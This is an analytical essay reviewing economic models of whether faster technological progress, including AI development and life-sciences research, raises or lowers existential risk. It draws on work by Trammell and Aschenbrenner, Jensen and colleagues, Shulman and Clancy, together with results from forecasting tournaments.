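At the risk-minimising speed, the step risk per year equals the state risk per year divided by ζ − 1, so the two risks are equal when ζ is 2.

Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and the step risk, at the present speed, is 0.4% a year. If ζ is 2, the best speed is half the present one, which lowers the step risk to 0.1% a year. The risk per unit of technology then falls by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 on a scale where the present speed is 1 and risks are in per cent. If ζ is 1.1, the best speed is about 2.3 times the present one, which raises the step risk to 1% a year. So two people could agree about every hazard rate today and still disagree about whether to slow research down or speed it up, because they disagree about ζ. It is hard to see how anyone could measure ζ for events that have never happened.

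The best speed can also differ between levels, since X is the sum of separate contributions from each level. A planner would move slowly through levels where the steps are dangerous and quickly through those where the danger comes from staying at the same level.

The paper's own claim has changed in this direction. The 2024 working paper says that acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, unless policy failures or the direct contribution of speed to risk are extreme. The December 2025 abstract says instead that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage from that version, quoted by 2PM, adds that this rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

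This is consistent with the equation above, in which v is zero only if a is zero. But a positive speed may be well below the present one. 2PM concludes from the paper that caution should mean steering research rather than slowing it. That goes too far, because slowing research lowers the risk in the example with ζ = 2.

### Protection that comes with time

The formula for state risk assumes that an acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard rate. But faster research may not bring some kinds of protection sooner. Rival governments may need decades to trust each other's inspectors, and a treaty can take just as long to negotiate when research is faster.

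Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple counterexample to their own result. Let the hazard rate be

A · (1 + t)^(−2)

so that technology always makes the world more dangerous, while policies and tools that don't depend on it make the world safer with each passing year. If technology grows like (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). X is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is 1 or more. An acceleration that takes k from just under 1 to just over it therefore lowers the chance of survival to zero.

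If we measure t in units of fifty years and the hazard rate starts at 1% a year, X is 0.5/(1 − k). The chance of survival is then 61% if technology stands still (k = 0), 37% if k = 0.5, and 8% if k = 0.8. Stagnation was fatal before but is the safest of these three cases, because the hazard rate no longer stays constant when research stops.

The earlier proof doesn't rule this out. In the earlier model, a technology that grows more dangerous forever makes X infinite at any speed, so acceleration cannot raise it. Outside protection can keep X finite even while technology keeps getting more dangerous, and acceleration can then raise X.

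Outside protection does not by itself make acceleration harmful, though. Suppose institutions lower the hazard rate by 3% a year whatever the laboratories do, and return to the case with n = 0.5 and a hazard rate of 1% a year today. X becomes 0.01/(0.03 + 0.5g). The chance of survival is 82% at 4% growth and 87% at 8%. Faster research still raises the chance of survival, but by 5 percentage points instead of the 17 it added when nothing else was lowering the risk. With n = −0.5, so that growth in both stocks raises the hazard rate, X is 0.01/(0.03 − 0.5g). Survival is 61% at 2% growth, 37% at 4%, and impossible at 6%. With outside protection, the sign of n therefore determines whether faster growth raises or lowers the chance of survival, whereas without it the sign determined only whether survival was possible.

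### A danger that ends at a known point

If a single event settles the danger, as the arrival of the first very powerful AI might, the risk depends on how ready the world is when it happens. Nothing done later could undo a bad transition, but after a good one the AI might remove many of the other dangers too.

Let the transition happen T years from now, and let the state risk until then be a per year. If the transition happened today it would add P to cumulative risk, and each year of preparation reduces that by a fraction q. Ignoring any risk afterwards,

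X = a·T + P·e^(−qT)

Waiting one more year adds a to X and subtracts q·P·e^(−qT). With a state risk of 0.1% a year, P = 0.1 and q = 3%, waiting lowers X at first, because the first year subtracts 0.3 percentage points and adds only 0.1. The two amounts become equal after about 37 years, by which time X has fallen from 0.1 to 0.07. If the state risk were 0.3% a year or more, any delay would raise X.

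The result depends on q, and joint production makes the value of q uncertain. Extra years before the transition are useful if researchers can prepare through theory, legislation and practice on today's systems. But if they can learn how to make powerful AI safe only by building AI that is nearly as powerful, the research that prepares them also brings the transition closer. A slowdown then gives them more years but less learning in each, and q may be close to zero. AI probably involves some of both, which is one reason informed people disagree about pauses.

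*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how the order in which technologies arrive affects total risk. It compares a 10% risk from artificial superintelligence with a combined risk of about 8%, based on Ord's estimates, from other technological dangers expected this century, such as engineered pandemics. If superintelligence came first and removed the other dangers, humanity would face only the 10% risk. If it came last, humanity would face both, or about 18% in total. A later arrival would be safer only if the extra time cut the AI risk from 10% to below 2%. That is a large reduction to expect from preparation, but the comparison assumes that a successful superintelligence would make everything else safe. The paper also warns that an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which could cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk.

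This benefit comes from changing the order in which technologies arrive, so only a project that speeds up AI relative to other technologies can produce it. Speeding up science in general also brings engineered pandemics forward, so the order stays the same.

The builders' preparedness also depends on more than the arrival date. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their effort between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected date forward, but the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives changes sign at a critical market size. Beyond that size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In such a model, P depends on why the date moved, so two events that each bring AGI forward by five years could have opposite effects on safety.

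### Researchers who add only danger

So far, all research has added to both stocks. Suppose that some other group, which may be a careless company or a weapons programme, adds u units a year to the hazard stock and nothing to the protective stock. Then

dS/dD = σR/(ηR + u)

and R no longer drops out. The more joint research there is, the larger its share of the total and the more safety knowledge the world has for each unit of hazard knowledge. A change of speed by one group has become a change of direction for the world.

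The hundred researchers add 300 units a year to S and 100 to D, and the thresholds are 6,000 for safety and 3,000 for catastrophe. On their own, they reach safety in 20 years, ten years before D would reach its threshold. If the others add 200 a year to D, it reaches its threshold after 10 years, when S is only halfway to its own. If the hundred researchers then stop work out of caution, D still reaches its threshold after 15 years, and S stays where it is.

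The careful group can prevent the catastrophe by working fast enough. If it multiplies its effort by x, S takes 20/x years and D takes 30/(x + 2) years, so S arrives first once x is greater than 4. At five times the effort, S takes 4 years and D about 4.3. Doubling or tripling the effort would only bring the catastrophe forward. Under this rule, a moderate acceleration is therefore worse than none, unless the few years lost have no value.

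The calculation also assumes that the others continue at the same pace. They may speed up because they read the published results or because they are afraid of losing. If they match every increase, D takes 10/x years and S takes 20/x, so D arrives first however much effort increases.

Accelerating only the others is harmful in all of these cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore limit their result to faster movement along a given path of technology. Subsidizing risky inventions that nobody would otherwise have made need not lower the risk. Ord argues that if advancing all progress together turned out to be bad, but advancing some parts of it was good, then advancing only the remaining parts would probably be worse than advancing everything. He suspects that science, technology and economic growth may be among those remaining parts, and that the case for progress may really be a case for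 moral and institutional progress.

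## How spending and behaviour respond to the new knowledge

The calculations so far assumed that new knowledge changes the hazard rate but not how much people spend or what risks they take. In practice, a country that gets richer may spend more on safety, and a company that learns how to make its product safer may then build a more dangerous product. Accounting for the first reaction makes research that adds to both stocks look better than it does when only the stocks are counted, and accounting for the second makes it look worse.

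### Why a richer society may buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the first reaction by giving a planner a single choice, x, the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The level of technology, A, is the most they could consume if they ignored safety. Then

C = A · x

hazard rate = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where C is consumption and δ̄ is a constant. If x is 0.9, society gives up a tenth of what it could consume, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky ways of making things. The exponents have new meanings here. When technology advances by 1% and x stays the same, the hazard rate rises by about α%. When x falls by 1%, the hazard rate falls by about β%.

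The condition α > 0 means every advance makes the world more dangerous unless people respond, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The condition β > α means their response can offset the danger. Substituting C/A for x gives a hazard rate of δ̄ · C^β · A^(α−β), which falls as technology advances if people hold consumption constant and put all the gains into safety. Without this condition, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero. The condition β > 1 gives safety spending diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting x from 1 to 0.9 removes 19% of the maximum hazard rate, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 removes only 3%.

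An advance in A is therefore a kind of joint production. It adds to the danger directly, and it gives people more to spend on protection. Whether they spend it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the exponent γ (gamma) measures in the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. With γ = 1.5, it is worth an eighth as much to someone who consumes four times as much. A catastrophe has a utility of zero, and the planner discounts the future at an annual rate ρ.

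The planner lowers x until the last 1% of consumption is worth exactly the risk that comes with it. That 1% is worth 1% of C^(1−γ), and it raises the hazard rate by β%. If v is the expected value of civilization's whole future, the two are equal when

C^(1−γ) = β · hazard rate · v

When γ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks as people get richer, because a 1% rise in consumption adds less utility for the rich than for the poor. Utility also has an upper limit, so v levels off. The hazard rate must then fall towards zero, and with steady growth in A it falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite. When γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant. When γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, too slowly for cumulative risk to be finite. Survival is therefore possible only if γ > 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies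 that support a value above 1, although those studies concern ordinary consumption rather than existential risk.

In a poor society, consumption is worth so much that the planner sacrifices none of it for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. The rate starts to fall only once the planner begins to make sacrifices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists draw for pollution and income.

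In their simulation, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, and both growth and the discount rate are 2% a year. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. The hazard rate peaks around year 100 at about 0.18% a year. In the long run it then falls at the rate

g · (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Here that is 0.4% a year, so halving the hazard rate takes about 170 years. The sacrifice is enormous. A century after the peak, people consume less than a third of what they could, though still about twice as much as they did at the peak.

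Slow growth in technology would not be enough for survival: if technology grew like t^k instead of exponentially, k would have to be above 5 with these values. The results also depend on the hazard function. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try another one, similar to the exponential form, in which safety spending buys layers of independent safeguards. The hazard then falls in the long run at a rate of g(γ − 1), or 1% a year, and people give up less consumption to achieve this.

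### What expected growth does to risk today

The value of the future, v, depends on the growth people expect. If they come to expect faster growth, they have more to lose, and the planner gives up more consumption now, before anyone is richer. With the simulation's values, a 10% rise in v lowers the present hazard rate by about 7%.

Good news about growth lowers risk only once people have begun making sacrifices for safety. In the simulation, even the highest possible v would not justify any sacrifice before about year 90, so such news does not lower risk in year 75. This is awkward because the world already spends something on preventing catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a variant in which the first small safety measures are extremely effective, so people make some sacrifices from the start, even while the hazard rate is still rising. The long-run results stay the same.

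Policy also changes the answer when danger comes from the speed of research. Without a response, going faster lowered cumulative risk only if ζ, the exponent on speed, was below 1. With this planner, a brief acceleration after sacrifices have begun lowers it whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 5 with the values above. The planner sees the extra danger and cuts x further. The calculation assumes that one sacrifice covers every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

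The effect of research that adds to both stocks depends heavily on its timing. Before sacrifices begin, a discovery that doubles A doubles the hazard rate for as long as the world stays at that level of A. In a rich society already making sacrifices, the same discovery lowers the hazard rate by about 13%.

In the same model, the planner responds to safer research by sacrificing less consumption, which offsets most of the reduction in risk. Suppose that research starts to produce more safety knowledge, so that δ̄ is half as large at every level of technology. If behaviour didn't change, the hazard rate would halve. But the planner now starts making sacrifices about two decades later, and in the long run allows about 32% more consumption than before, so the hazard rate ends up only 13% lower. People are still better off, because they get more of both safety and consumption.

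### Risk compensation

Economists call this second reaction risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman made the classic claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024) asks how large the offset could be for a laboratory deploying AI in a forum post, *Notes on risk compensation*.

Let S be the safety work that outsiders have done, and let Q be how capable the laboratory makes its system or how widely it deploys it. (The post writes C for Q.) The probability of survival is e^(−Q/S). If the world survives, the laboratory gets a utility of Q + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe, in the laboratory's own view. It chooses Q to maximize

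e^(−Q/S) · (Q + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives 1/(Q + k) = 1/S. The left-hand side is the proportional gain from a little more capability, and the right-hand side is the proportional loss in the chance of survival. So Q = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k, and the probability of survival is

e^(−(1 − k/S))

| Safety work S | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 1, with Q at most 3 |
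|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 33% | 37% | 41% | 74% |

If k is zero, the offset is full. The laboratory uses all the extra safety to build something more capable, and the probability of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, meaning the laboratory considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, the offset is only partial. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is the usual case, the offset is more than full. At S = 1, the laboratory deploys nothing and everyone survives. Raising S to 2 makes deployment worth the risk to the laboratory, whose expected utility rises from 1 to 1.21, but the safety work leaves anyone who cares only about survival worse off.

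Trammell explains this by comparing safety work to a cut in the price of capability. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper may spend the savings on more potatoes, or may buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. A laboratory with a positive k does the second, giving up some chance of survival for more capability.

The last column shows what happens when capability has an upper limit. Once the laboratory is doing everything it would do if safety were no concern, further safety work raises survival because the laboratory can't respond by increasing capability. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical. Nobody would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early safety improvements probably increased the number of crashes by making people willing to fly. Later improvements made flying much safer, because passengers gain little from a reckless pilot. In motor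 racing, by contrast, a little more speed can win the race, and there is especially strong evidence that drivers respond to safety improvements by taking more risks.

Trammell judges that compensation is usually only partial. It also takes time, and until it happens the safety work gives its full protection. But misjudgement can make things worse. If k is zero and the laboratory believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, it doubles Q, and the chance of survival drops from 37% to 14%.

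A reader replied that AI developers were not holding back much, so there was little for them to offset. Trammell mostly agreed about 2024, but thought this could change once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk. The reader added that much technical safety work also helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, which can make a developer more careful.

The effect of joint production depends on whether the developer is holding back. Suppose research adds to S and also raises the upper limit on Q. A developer already at the limit will use the new capability, and survival improves only if S grows by a larger percentage than the limit does. A developer who stays well below the limit out of caution gains nothing from a higher one, so the hazard knowledge is harmless in that case. The safety knowledge still leads that developer to a riskier deployment.

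These two routes are easy to confuse in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, makes the systems more reliable. Trammell suggests that this may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models. That would be risk compensation, and it would occur even if nobody had learned anything from the method about building more capable systems.

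### When better performance makes safety dearer

With several developers, competition adds to the problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. With a and b for the exponents that they call α and β,

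performance = B · (computing power for performance)^b

safety = A · (computing power for safety)^a · performance^(−θ)

A and B are the productivity of the two kinds of work. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. θ could be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which customers will not buy unless they are both capable and safe.

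If a developer doubles both amounts of computing power, safety is multiplied by 2^(a−θb). With a = b = 0.5, safety falls by 29% if θ = 2 and rises by 19% if θ = 0.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many parameter values and found that, for identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers safety exactly when θ > a/b, but they did not prove this mathematically.

If research raises both stocks, A and B, by 10% and developers use computing power as before, safety is multiplied by 1.1^(1−θ). It falls by about 9% if θ is 2 and rises by about 5% if θ is 0.5. The value of θ plays the same role here as the scale effect did for the hazard rate. There is little evidence on the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues point to experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but those models are far from a system that could cause a catastrophe.

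A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, and Jensen and colleagues say it would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake. A small subsidy to the same developer can make things worse.

### Is the problem poverty or rivalry?

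Aschenbrenner's earlier draft also has a planner who buys more safety as society grows richer. Carl Shulman objected that the draft assumes away nearly the whole problem. He argued that a world that collectively weighed consumption against danger would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. In his view, countries and companies take catastrophic risks because they fear losing to each other, and they would do so however rich they were.

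Neglecting losses abroad makes catastrophe much more likely, but it does not overturn the favourable case. A country with 5% of the world's people suffers about a twentieth of the loss from a global catastrophe. If decision-makers count only their own country's share, v/20 replaces v in the planner's equation. With the simulation's parameter values, sacrifices then begin about 110 years later, the hazard rate peaks about nine times as high, and the chance of surviving from today falls from 65% to about 2%. The hazard rate still falls eventually, though, and faster growth still lowers cumulative risk.

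Rivalry is different because the reward for taking risks may not lose its value as people get richer. In the planner's equation, C^(1−γ) shrinks with wealth. Suppose instead that a little more danger gives an advantage over a rival, and that this advantage is always worth the same amount, G. The hazard rate then settles at G/(βv), so catastrophe is eventually certain. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the competitors want. Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), finds that if racing increases consumption, the competitors stop once they are rich enough, though often later than they should. Shulman's competitors are trying to avoid conquest, so they may not stop even when they are rich.

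Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that bad policy reverses their result only if it is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. They also cite evidence against their own assumption of a good planner. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more to prevent them, even if they count only the interests of people alive today. When asked whether safety spending might therefore do more good than growth, Aschenbrenner agreed that it could. He added that the effect of such spending may be temporary, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth leaves people richer, and more willing to pay for safety, from then on.

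Neither side has measured how strong the rivalry is. Shulman's examples show that neglect and conflict occur, and they make it hard to use the simulation's 65% as a forecast.

### Danger that comes from the knowledge itself

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve probably the best argument that today's danger is temporary. He doubts it because the hazard rate in Aschenbrenner's draft rises with consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens and AI, grow with technology.

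Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model survives this criticism. It puts technology directly into the hazard rate, through A^α, but it also assumes that the hazard rate would fall to zero if society devoted everything to safety. Devoting enough to safety can therefore remove any danger that knowledge creates.

Suppose instead that spending cannot reduce 1% of the danger, perhaps because the instructions for a weapon are already public. In the simulation, this part adds only about 0.002% a year to the hazard rate at its peak. But it grows with technology at 2% a year, and after about 230 years it alone is as large as the whole hazard rate was at the peak. From then on, extra wealth cannot stop the hazard rate from rising. New protective knowledge might still stop it, so the yield ratio of research matters more than the willingness to pay.

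Thorstad also objects that safety research can itself be dangerous. His example is asteroid deflection technology, which people could also use for mining or war. Leading writers on existential risk think it would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Safety spending in the policy model has no such side effect, because it lowers the hazard rate without adding to knowledge. A richer society that spends money on research like this may get more danger along with the protection.

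## The life sciences: an estimate of whether faster science is worth its dangers

Clancy's cost-benefit study, drafted in 2023 and revised in May 2024, quantifies this problem for the life sciences. In its model, science both makes people richer and healthier and brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year, and adds up everyone's wellbeing in each.

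### What a year of science is worth

He starts with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. From then on, everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year in an engineered pandemic. The parent can delay the danger by a year, but only by stopping science for a year. If science continues, the child lives through one more dangerous year, and if the child dies there will be no grandchild either, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life is better by a fraction x because of higher income and by a fraction y because of better health. The two sides balance when

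2d = x + y

Clancy puts x at about 0.125% and y at about 0.26%, which gives a break-even d of roughly 0.2% a year.

The full model keeps this structure but treats time more carefully. Science contributes a quarter of a percentage point to annual income growth and accounts for about 56% of the rise in life expectancy. A discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the benefits start after 74 years. The danger starts after only 15 years, because a virus made in one country can spread worldwide within months.

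Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, most likely because of AI. He counts ordinary benefits and harms only for as long as present conditions last, so a benefit 74 years away counts for about 22% of its full value.

He compares the result with giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred version, a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good (his closing discussion says 60). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he used made-up numbers to show what this could mean for a funder. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If $1 billion a year made that spending 10% more effective, the gain would be like an extra $36 billion of science, worth some $2.5 trillion.

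| Danger estimate | Added mortality per year (d) | Return, simpler health model | Return, more realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Domain experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.15% (simpler) or 0.13% (realistic) | 0 | 0 |

The simpler model gives much higher returns because a one-year pause lowers population growth forever. In the more realistic model, health gains shrink as people approach a maximum age of 120, and the number of births doesn't depend on science. But the break-even mortality is similar in both, at about four times the experts' figure in the simpler model and more than three times in the other. On these numbers, faster science is clearly worth its dangers if engineered pandemics never end civilization.

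### Where the danger estimates come from

The figures for d come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which forecasters debated long-run threats and then revised their answers. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in short-term forecasting tournaments. Up to 89 superforecasters but only 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions that Clancy uses.

The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10%. Nobody forecast d directly, so Clancy infers it from these forecasts. He first removes the effect of forecasters who expect no pandemic because they expect AI to transform the world first. He then looks for a jump in yearly risk that fits the answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The yearly chance of such a pandemic rises from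 0.04% to 0.08% around 2038 for superforecasters, and from 0.18% to 0.58% around 2037 for experts. Finally, he assumes that pandemics killing 1–10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%.

The experts' estimate of added mortality is roughly 20 times the superforecasters'. The experts' figure is equivalent to an extra pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 in 2021 every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' to one every 48 years. Their implied yearly risks of extinction once the danger begins differ by a factor of more than 140, at about 0.023% for experts and 0.00016% for superforecasters. Extinction accounts for more than half of the experts' added mortality, so the mortality and extinction estimates overlap.

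These conversions are uncertain. The forecasts vary so much that Clancy calls them only weak evidence that a distinct period of danger is coming.

### How much future is at stake

Extinction also destroys whatever would have come after present conditions end, such as a long and rich future with advanced AI. Let V be the value of that future and d_x the yearly extinction risk. Bringing the danger forward by a year costs close to

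d_x · V

The exact formula has another factor, which here is within about 1% of 1. Both sides are easier to compare when measured in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' mortality forecasts and the realistic health model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. With the experts' forecasts, it is worth about eight days.

Dividing by d_x gives the value of V at which the benefits of science equal its expected harms. This is about 19,000 years of present world wellbeing with the superforecasters' risk estimate and about 95 years with the experts'. The simpler health model gives about 91,000 and 470 years, respectively.

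Many people would say that humanity has more than 95 good years ahead but would be less sure of 19,000. The answer depends heavily on how much one discounts the distant future. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, the future is worth about 95 years at a discount rate of 1.4% and about 19,000 at 0.05%. An earlier study for Open Philanthropy, the funder where Clancy worked, used 0.2%, which gives about 1,750 years. Because that lies between the two figures, science should go ahead if the superforecasters are right but pause if the experts are right.

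Without discounting, the expected value of a very unlikely future can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Clancy's example is a one-in-a-trillion chance that people settle the galaxy and live there in vast numbers for billions of years. Counting that possibility would make even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk too high to justify faster science.

### Better science that brings the danger forward

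So far the model has no protective stock S. The danger begins when science passes a certain level, as if the hazard stock D had a single threshold, and nothing researchers learn afterwards makes it better or worse. All of science's benefits are to income and health, and the danger ends only when AI or some other upheaval changes the world.

Clancy then assumes that science can also reduce the danger. He imagines a programme that improves scientific institutions enough to give the world an extra year of progress. The danger arrives a year earlier but is permanently a little milder. To guess how much milder, he notes that a year of science adds about 0.19 years to a life expectancy of 72.8, equivalent to cutting the ordinary risk of death by 0.26%. He assumes the same proportional cut for engineered pandemics.

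This makes little difference for ordinary mortality. The value of the extra year rises by 6% with the experts' figures and does not change noticeably with the superforecasters'. The break-even mortality in the simpler model rises from about 0.15% to 0.18%.

For extinction one can work out how large the cut would have to be. If present conditions have a 2% chance of ending each year, a danger that starts now lasts 50 years on average. Delaying it by a year reduces the expected exposure to 49 years, because something else may end the danger at any time. A programme that brings the danger forward by a year and cuts the yearly risk by a fraction r therefore breaks even when

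50 · (1 − r) = 49

so r has to be 2%, nearly eight times the estimated 0.26%. With the experts' figure of 0.02286% a year, the cumulative extinction risk is as follows.

| | Expected years of danger | Cut in yearly risk | Cumulative extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 49 | none | 1.120% |
| Faster science only | 50 | none | 1.143% |
| Faster and better science | 50 | 0.26% | 1.140% |
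| Break-even | 50 | 2% | 1.120% |
| A much more protective programme | 50 | 5% | 1.086% |

The estimated improvement offsets only about an eighth of the harm from the earlier arrival. It raises the break-even value of the future by about a sixth, to roughly 22,000 years using the superforecasters' risk estimate and 111 years using the experts'.

The 2% comes entirely from the assumption about how long the danger lasts, because the required cut equals the yearly chance that something else ends the danger. Clancy also derives that chance from the tournament and gets between 0.05% and 0.7% a year, which he considers too low. At 0.2%, near the middle of that range, the danger would last 500 years on average, and a permanent cut of 0.26% would more than make up for the lost year. At 10%, the danger would last ten years on average, and the programme would have to cut the risk by a tenth. Better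 science is therefore a good defence if the danger will last for centuries, but a poor one if AI will soon end it, for better or worse.

The 0.26% is little more than a placeholder. Clancy offers two reasons why better science might reduce the danger. One is that competent institutions respond better to emergencies. He cites a study of COVID-19 by Omberg and Tabarrok, who found that countries' official preparedness scores barely predicted how they fared. Countries with more capable governments did somewhat better, but the result was not robust.

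The other reason is a small model that comes closer to joint production. A single stock of scientific knowledge grows at a rate g, and fixed shares of it, s and o, become safe and offensive capabilities. Large organizations can use a new capability at once, while small groups have to wait T years until it gets cheap. If attackers are always small groups, then

safe capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s/o) · (1 + g)^T

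Suppose the wait is 20 years. If growth rises from 2% to 3% a year, the ratio goes up by 22%, even if most discoveries are more useful for attack than defence. The stock S uses today's knowledge while the stock D uses knowledge from 20 years ago, so faster growth widens the gap between them.

The ratio stays higher only if growth stays faster. After a single burst of progress, attackers catch up 20 years later and the ratio returns to its earlier level. AI can also shorten the wait. If it gives small groups half of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the same rise in growth improves the ratio by only 8%. A higher ratio lowers the hazard rate only if the scale effect doesn't outweigh it. The timing in this model is also more favorable than in the main calculation, where the danger starts 59 years before the benefits.

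### Science that ends the danger

Science might also provide a way out of the danger, perhaps through rapid vaccines or better detection. Clancy argues for this possibility but doesn't include it in his equations. His evidence is that researchers move quickly towards urgent health problems. Funding at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease. The NIH's infectious disease institute grew rapidly after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s when officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about one in twenty new scientific papers was related to COVID-19.

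The forecasts suggest the same thing. Even after Clancy removes the effect of AI, the experts' estimate of the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters' estimate falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Nobody asked the forecasters whether they expected science to cause the fall.

Suppose that at today's pace science creates the danger after 15 years and ends it after 65. If science becomes permanently 10% faster, the danger starts after 13.6 years and ends after 59.1, so it lasts 45.5 years instead of 50. At the experts' estimate of extinction risk, the cumulative risk falls from 1.14% to 1.04%. This is the usual benefit of acceleration when the danger is a state risk. A one-off gain of a year before the danger starts would not shorten it, because the start and end would both come a year earlier.

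If there is a 2% chance each year that AI or something else ends the danger first, the expected time in danger is 23.2 years at the present pace of science and 22.6 years at the faster one, so most of the benefit disappears. At 3%, the two paces are about equally dangerous. At 5%, faster science raises the expected time from 8.3 to 8.7 years. Clancy makes the same qualification in words, saying that faster science reduces extinction risk so long as the chance of leaving present conditions is not too high.

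He himself thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case pausing is pointless, and another even chance that science can reduce the danger. This leaves a probability of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He declines to turn this into an expected value, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. If we calculate it anyway, a 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk plus a 75% chance of the superforecasters' puts the break-even at a little under 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Anyone who values the future at more than that would still want to pause, at least if they ignore the chance that science lowers the risk.

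Clancy would rather treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own funding. That seems reasonable for most grants, since few have much to do with pathogens. He makes an exception for fields whose risks are unusually obvious, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous.

### What has changed since the tournament

The verdict depends heavily on whom one believes, and Clancy prefers the superforecasters for several reasons. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. He also had thin evidence that generalists have a better track record on such questions.

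The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 questions that now have known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the results don't favour either extinction estimate.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. This matters because AI affects both when the danger starts and when it ends.

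Newer estimates of biological risk are hard to compare with the old ones because they concern smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The tournament's threshold of 1% of humanity is about 800 times higher. The experts' estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In a related scenario where AI helps half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

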